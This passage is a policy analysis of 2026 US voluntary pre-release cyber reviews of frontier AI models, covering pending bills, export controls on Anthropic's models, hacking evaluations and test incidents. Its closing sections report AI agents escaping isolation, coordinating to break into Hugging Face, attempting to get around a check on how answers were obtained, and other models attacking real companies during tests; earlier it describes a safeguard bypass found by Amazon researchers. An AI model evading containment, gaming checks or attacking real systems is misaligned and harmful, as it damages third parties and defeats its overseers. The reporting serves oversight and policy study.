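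The review itself could also be harder on a small company. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, and Nolan understood this to cover the developer's own staff. A large developer's engineers could use its other models in the meantime, but an 80-person company might have no other model as good and could lose much of a month's work.

Most small developers will not face this problem, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. It affects the few that are close to catching up with the leaders and are most likely to compete with them.

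If the seven pages were published, this company would probably learn whom to contact, what to send and how officials would protect it. If the definition of a covered model is as loose as Axios' sources say, the company would still have to ask whether the model was covered. A Semafor columnist doubted that the government was concealing much, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". But publication would let outsiders see how loose the definition was and press the agencies to write a better one.

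## The case for binding law

Developers could ignore even a published framework. A company could hand over one model in spring and withhold the next in autumn, and it would face no penalty under the September accord for breaking the promises it made in that agreement.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the June order but said, "I would go farther." According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), he wanted Congress to pass his bill, which would "make that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, also asked Congress to make the reviews mandatory.

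The case for binding law rests largely on competition. In September Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for record share sales would "voluntarily regulate themselves as opposed to maximize the value of that IPO" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). Competitive pressure affects well-meaning companies too, since waiting for a review can put them behind a rival that skips it.

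Suppose two companies have equally good models ready, and either could take $200 million of sales from the other by launching a month earlier. Each thinks a government review is worth $50 million to it, because the testers may catch a serious flaw. If its rival waits for review, a company gains $200 million by launching at once but only $50 million by waiting too. If its rival launches, it loses $150 million by waiting and breaks even by launching. Each does better to skip the review whatever the other does, so the government tests neither model, and both companies miss out on the $50 million each would gain if a law made them both wait.

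Companies are less tempted to refuse a review when it overlaps with their own final checks, and no leading developer is known to have refused one in 2026 for commercial reasons. The harder test will come when a review is more disruptive, for instance because officials find a problem that would take two months to fix.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

The White House had already tried voluntary promises once. In July 2023 President Biden's officials announced the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to:

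- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- help outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- study the risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

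Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, including eight that joined in September 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, through the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

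The average score was 53%. The original seven companies averaged 69%, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, Amazon and Meta at 67% each, and Inflection at 37%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the institute that became CAISI.

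A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason to say little about how, and only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. But some of the scoring was generous. Eight companies that make no audio or image models got all four points for marking AI-generated content, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done anyway. For example, all 16 published their models' capabilities, which is good marketing and which they might have done without a promise.

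The White House arranged no monitoring of the commitments, so nearly a year and a half later outsiders still could not tell whether companies had done much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to such commitments publish a report after six months. For the September accord, that report would be due in late March 2027, but the published terms do not require one.

The 2023 wording also left room for reinterpretation. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed just behind the leader had promised nothing about its new models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

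Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that promises are a normal stage on the way to law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that companies learn what works by trying to keep their commitments, successful methods become industry practice, and legislators can then make them binding. The September accord similarly says that codifying its steps "may make sense" over time, and the 2023 announcement said that the Biden administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. Three states have since passed laws on frontier safety, so the process has partly worked, but Congress has not completed it.

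### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill covers anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its duties begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run.

The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights. The programme would run classified tests for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts by a system to deceive the people overseeing it. Serious harm to civil liberties, competition or the labour market also counts, but would be hard to measure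 by testing a model.

A company that hadn't taken part could not release its system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't name the official who would collect the fine. It also has no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report. The bill sets no deadline for the testers either, so it is unclear when a developer has done enough to launch. The programme is partly meant to inform Congress. The secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

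The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, listed no further action as of June 2026, and no later vote is known. Hawley was still promoting the bill in September. He said the administration was doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

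### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, during the talks on the voluntary framework. The bill uses the same computing threshold as Hawley's, but a developer's duties grow with its size. Developers in each tier of the table also have the duties listed for the tiers above it.

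| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce; report risks from internal use of models, normally every three months |
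| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The top tier would fix a weakness in the September accord, under which the outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. The bill's verifiers would judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would send their findings to the company and the government at the same time. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence. But the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason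 to be thorough.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $5 billion of revenue over three years, $1 million is about a fifth of average daily revenue.

The commerce secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

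Despite these powers, the bill would not require a company to give the government a model before release, so the early-access window would still have been voluntary if the bill had been law in July. The bill would have had more effect after an accident. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' press release, Representative Erin Houchin cited the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, so the developer would have had to report one to Commerce within three days of learning of it.

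In early September the FRONTIER Act was pending in committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, 2026). One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass. No floor vote on it is known as of December, and it and Hawley's bill will both lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A later bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, comes closest to a compulsory version of the August framework. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require developers to give the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. The board would also set technical standards that it could enforce. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the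 Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority.

A compulsory review could still be ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in its comments on OpenAI's June blueprint, which proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. With a small testing staff, CAISI might often miss it, leaving companies free to launch before the tests were finished. Warner's 45-day period would raise the same staffing concern.

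### Liability and state law

Some supporters of binding rules would rely less on testing and more on making developers pay for the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by frontier models, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The bill would apply to harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute argues that developers now use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

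Liability could make companies less willing to skip a review. Suppose skipping it gains a company $15 million in early sales but raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, an expected cost of $20 million. The company profits by skipping the review if other people bear that cost, but does better to wait if it has to pay for the damage itself.

This works only if the company expects victims to win in court and can afford to pay them. A developer that a disaster would bankrupt has less to fear from the largest claims. Insurance could help, but Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance without liability won't make companies bear the costs of what they do. A firm has little reason to insure against damage it doesn't have to pay for. The institute's high thresholds would also exclude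 most break-ins, including one that cost a hospital $5 million without causing wider disruption.

Ordinary negligence law already applies to such cases, and a developer that declines a federal review can still be held liable. Wildeford notes that industry practice, which often starts as voluntary commitments, can become the standard a court uses to judge whether a company took reasonable care. If most leading developers submit their models for review, the hospital's lawyers could cite a developer's refusal as evidence of carelessness. They would still have to prove that the refusal contributed to the break-in, which would be difficult if a review might have missed the problem.

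State laws also apply to the companies they cover, even those that never contact CAISI or otherwise cooperate with Washington. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as "closely related" laws on frontier safety. It groups them with rules on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports.

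The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version with a three-year ban, but the ban in the bill as introduced has no end date. This has made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Their objection is reasonable, because states already have laws, while the federal replacement would need new regulations, a new office and licensed verifiers before it fully worked. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so the hospital could probably still sue for negligence.

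### The objections to a new law

Like the administration, BBB National Programs warns that rules fall behind the technology. The two bills' shared threshold is an example. The threshold is based on the computing power used in training, so a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power would escape both bills. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, and Hawley's bill would require Congress to approve any new definition. The June order handles this better by covering models according to their hacking ability, though a law could do the same.

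The FRONTIER Act would also take effect slowly. If it became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Even if Commerce licensed a verifier that day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. By then, a company that released a major model every four months would have released four. Definitions can take even longer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. These delays are a good reason to write simple duties, such as Warner's 45 days of access, into the law itself. They are a weaker reason to have no law, since a voluntary scheme can also be vague and slow.

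The more immediate obstacles are political. By mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to pass, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any to reach a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue after the November elections, but no AI safety bill is known to have passed since.

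House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium and said that a halt would make the United States lose its edge over China (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). That argument applies to a moratorium, which neither Hawley's bill nor the FRONTIER Act contains. On the morning of the accord he said of the coming safeguards, "I hope it's voluntary," and predicted that companies would want to reassure investors and consumers (Political Wire, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'*, 2026). Some investors may prefer a cautious company, but Schatz argued that investors also reward growth.

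Johnson had also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This assumes a company can slow down alone without losing its customers to a faster rival, which supporters of binding law doubt.

Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" in September and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He was right that officials can act without a new law, as they did when they put export controls on Anthropic's models in June, but they chose when to impose and lift those controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could demand a hearing on an emergency order, and the government would have to show that the evidence supported the order.

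## Was taking part voluntary in practice?

Officials had power over AI companies under existing law, which makes it harder to say how voluntary the reviews were. They could not use the June order to set up a licensing scheme, but a company thinking of declining a review still had to consider what the Commerce Department might do under other laws. The best evidence of how much this mattered comes from three releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of the July talks.

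### Anthropic and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the June order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by early June.

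Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers before launching Fable 5, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says only that officials raised no objections.

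Amazon's researchers then found a way around the safeguards, though how serious it was is disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique produced only minor findings and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

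Accounts of Friday 12 June also conflict. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior administration official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Fox Business' sources also said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the June order.

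At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It mentioned the risk of military intelligence users in China or Russia, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics.

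### How an export control reached American users

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Exporters usually need a government licence for certain products, destinations or customers. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter expressly included deemed exports, so it covered a French student using Fable 5 in Ohio as well as a customer in Paris.

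A chipmaker can check where it ships its chips, but Anthropic sold access over the internet and had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality at the moment of use. If an online service has a million American accounts and cannot tell which 50,000 belong to foreign nationals, it has to break the law or shut out all one million. Anthropic therefore cut off every customer, at home and abroad, but kept selling its other models.

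The Commerce Department often sends companies private "is-informed" letters requiring a licence for particular transactions, mostly sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

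Whether the letter was lawful is less clear. Export-control experts told Reuters that customers use an AI model remotely and that the regulations do not control remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes Lutnick as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover mere use. Anthropic objected but complied, and no court is known to have ruled on the question before Lutnick withdrew the controls. A company that received a similar letter might win in court, but its model could be off the market until then.

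### What Anthropic had to do

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which made the product slightly worse for customers.

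The security gain may have been small. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's reported view is awkward for the administration, because when a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he named CAISI as the office that assesses such risks. CAISI could have thought well of the safeguards overall and still worried about this one bypass, but it has not published its assessment.

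Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. It returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

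The second letter came with conditions that Anthropic had agreed to, which were to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

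So from July Anthropic had a specific reason to fear not cooperating. It is less certain that these commitments included early access for officials. In a blog post on the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised such access for models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. But press accounts of Lutnick's letter mention only "protocols". Anthropic might well have made the promise anyway, since it had let the government test its models for nearly two years before the dispute.

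### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. Officials are not known to have cited any legal authority for the request.

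A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own.

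Sam Altman told his staff about the request on Wednesday 24 June and spoke to Lutnick the same day. According to The Decoder, Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, although the company had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials. No account says that Lutnick mentioned export controls. But Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days on his orders, with no date for its return, and Altman was almost certainly aware of that.

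The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The Information reported that Altman had told staff in a memo on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably closer to the truth, since the government's messages naming cleared partners, which it later withheld from Protect Democracy, began the same day.

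CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced it would release the model to everyone, which it did on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration but, as Smillie notes, did not say what they were. They may have been new safeguards, or just changes to the launch plan.

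OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official's statement was legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported warning about sign-offs two weeks earlier.

Officials did not treat every new model this way. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and neither is known to have limited its launch at the government's request. But both companies were still trying to catch up with the leaders, so their models may not have been good enough at hacking to cause concern.

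### Google and the later reviews

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, on 21 July and said it had already given the model to officials. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reports that at first only governments and selected partners could use it, through Google's security tool CodeMender. There is no sign of a legal order, a delay or a change that officials requested.

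Google had its own reasons to start with a limited release, although the release resembles the trusted-partner stage in the June order. A model that specialises in finding software flaws is most useful to defenders, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview in April, before any order existed. Governments were also among the intended customers. An agency can use a model to search its own software without judging whether the model is safe to sell, so giving officials early access is only modest evidence of a review.

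Less is known about individual reviews after July. Altman praised the September review of OpenAI's Astra, and Curi reported on the reviews in October, but neither mentioned a company declining to take part or officials holding up a release. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process. He may have been right, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a review went smoothly for that reason or because the company knew what officials would object to and changed its plans before they asked.

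### Two explanations for the same cooperation

The administration says that the ban on licensing held and that the companies chose to cooperate. Its critics suspect that the threat of export controls deterred the companies from refusing. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly restored Mythos 5, as the beginnings of a system that gives the government control over releases. Axios called the case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

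Each account leads to different expectations:

| Situation | If companies are free to decline | If the threat drives cooperation | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has yet used export controls on a model | Companies already allow testing | Few companies allow testing | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024 |
| A company dislikes what officials ask | It refuses or bargains | It complains and accepts | OpenAI objected to the staged release but accepted it |
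| Officials discuss a refusal | They call it the company's decision | They mention penalties | A White House official did the first, Kessler the second |
| A developer declines review of a highly capable model | It releases the model without penalty | It faces controls or some other cost | No known case |

The first row is good evidence for the administration's position. Companies accepted government testing nearly two years before the Anthropic letter, and Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But in 2024 the companies agreed to let officials test their models, whereas in June 2026 OpenAI also gave the government a say in who could buy one of its models and when. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred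 long term model".

Kessler's remarks are the most direct evidence of pressure. On 14 July Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government had the authority to make the next frontier developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In S&P Global's paraphrase, he was referring to companies that do not follow the pathway in the June order. He was answering a question, and in his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked for more enforcement staff but did not mention Anthropic. His answer is therefore weak evidence of a settled policy. Still, he was the official in charge of export controls, speaking to Congress at about the time the companies were commenting on the draft framework.

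Other officials had used similar language in June, when they complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" that month's order, even though the order places no duty on companies.

Anthropic took part in testing and released its model, then disagreed with the government over how quickly to fix a reported flaw. The episode shows that officials could take a model off the market within days of its launch, even though it had been tested. It does not show that they would do the same to a company that declined testing, because Anthropic never refused a review. If testing gives companies no protection, they have slightly less reason to agree to it, unless they expect worse treatment for declining.

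Anthropic may also have been a special case. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. If the controls stemmed from that dispute, OpenAI and Google had less to fear. But OpenAI had no comparable dispute and still faced restrictions on GPT-5.6 within two weeks, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Axios' source described the restrictions as "what's happening with models of that caliber."

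A threat can influence a company even if officials probably won't carry it out. Suppose a developer can accept a limited release for 14 days, or refuse and risk a total shutdown. If it expects a shutdown to last 60 days, refusing loses more days on average once the chance of a shutdown is above 14/60, or about 23%. If it expects 19 days, the length of Fable 5's shutdown, the chance would have to be above about 74%. When OpenAI made its decision, nobody outside the government knew how long Fable 5 would be gone, so the threat was probably at its strongest then. Fable 5's return on 1 July would have weakened it slightly. Counting days also understates the risk to a company preparing to sell shares, since investors may worry more about an unexplained shutdown than a planned delay.

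The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the arrangement. The leading companies would most likely have let CAISI test their models anyway. OpenAI's staged release is harder to explain without the threat, because the company disliked it, had a finished product, and accepted government approval of individual customers within two weeks of the Anthropic order. Too little is known about Google to say which explanation applies.

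### What would settle it

The clearest evidence that taking part was voluntary would be a case where a developer declined review of a model among the best at hacking, released it on schedule and suffered no penalty. The same outcome with a weaker model would be little evidence, because officials might not have cared about it. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after the launch, so a similar response would probably become obvious fairly quickly. Lost government contracts or exclusion from an official's invitation list would be much harder to trace to the refusal.

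A penalty after a refusal would not by itself prove that the company was punished for refusing. Officials would say they had acted because the model was dangerous, as Kessler did when the committee asked him about Anthropic's model, according to S&P Global. The refusal would be the likely reason if the government immediately shut down the model of a company that had refused, but gave a company that had cooperated a month to fix an equally serious flaw.

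Congress or the courts could also provide evidence without anyone taking that risk. If a court ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, the government would lose much of its leverage over American developers. Companies that had been cooperating out of fear would then bargain harder or decline. The effect would be similar if the Commerce Department published a rule that it would not use export controls merely because a company skipped a review. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The full text of the government's correspondence with OpenAI in June would show whether anyone mentioned export controls when asking the company to wait.

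## What a test before release can and cannot catch

Even if every leading developer hands over its models, a review helps only if the testers look for the right dangers. The June order has them measure hacking ability, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished framework in the same terms. The official tests are classified, but they probably resemble the several hacking evaluations that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in 2026.

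### How testers measure hacking ability

Testers mostly use three kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide secret data, the "flag", on a computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In an exploit-writing task, they show the model a known flaw and score how powerful an attack it can build. On a cyber range, the model has to work its way through a whole simulated network.

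CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, describes the method in full. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, with three American models that had their outer safeguards turned off. The exploit-writing test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome software that runs web-page code. A model earns credit for up to 16 milestones on each flaw, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The capture-the-flag test draws on a collection of 285 difficult puzzles.

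| Model | Exploit writing | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview on exploit writing but slightly ahead on the puzzles, by little more than the margin of error. UK AISI also found the two nearly level on its hardest puzzles, with 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A 50% threshold on CAISI's exploit-writing test would cover only Mythos Preview, while a 60% threshold on CAISI's puzzles would cover both models.

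A test score is also only a lower bound on what a model can do. The AI Security Institute let each model process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on its simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker who paid for more computing power could probably get further.

The exercises soon become too easy. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster rate, The Decoder reported. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's 32-step test network. By late July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had also done so in one of ten attempts.

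K3 was still well behind the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never managed to run code of its choice in the 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Even so, a rule that applied to any model able to take over the network once in ten attempts would cover K3. The August framework would reportedly exempt it because its weights are public.

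The two institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after K3's release. Thirty days should therefore be enough to measure hacking ability, at least for testers with their exercises ready. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but few of the results are public, so outsiders cannot check how well they predicted what the models later did. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported on 7 July that fixed exercises no longer showed how the best models behave in realistic settings. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems the same week.

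### The incidents of July to September

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the break-in for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been working on impossible tasks. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They were trying to get past a further check on how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI had never put such a check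 in place.

The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than their message count, which they took directly from the message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had put Sol on general sale on 9 July, after government testing, and the break-in began the next day. The episode shows that a model can help to attack a real company within days of completing a government review. It does not prove that the released product was unsafe, because the agents in the test ran with weaker safeguards than customers get.

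OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases among 141,006 test runs. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth, and said that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. The four cases were:

- an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems in January;
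- Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and took data;
- Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems then ran;
- an internal research model, which broke into a company's application but stopped when its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

In every case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

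Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and changed something inside them. Two days later Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question how Meta authorised tests with reduced safeguards. The outside testing firm, Irregular, had also built the environments for Anthropic's four cases. It told Reuters that Meta's incident involved the "exact same" problem, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The five cases are therefore weak evidence that models often escape from sealed environments, which only OpenAI's agents are known to have done.

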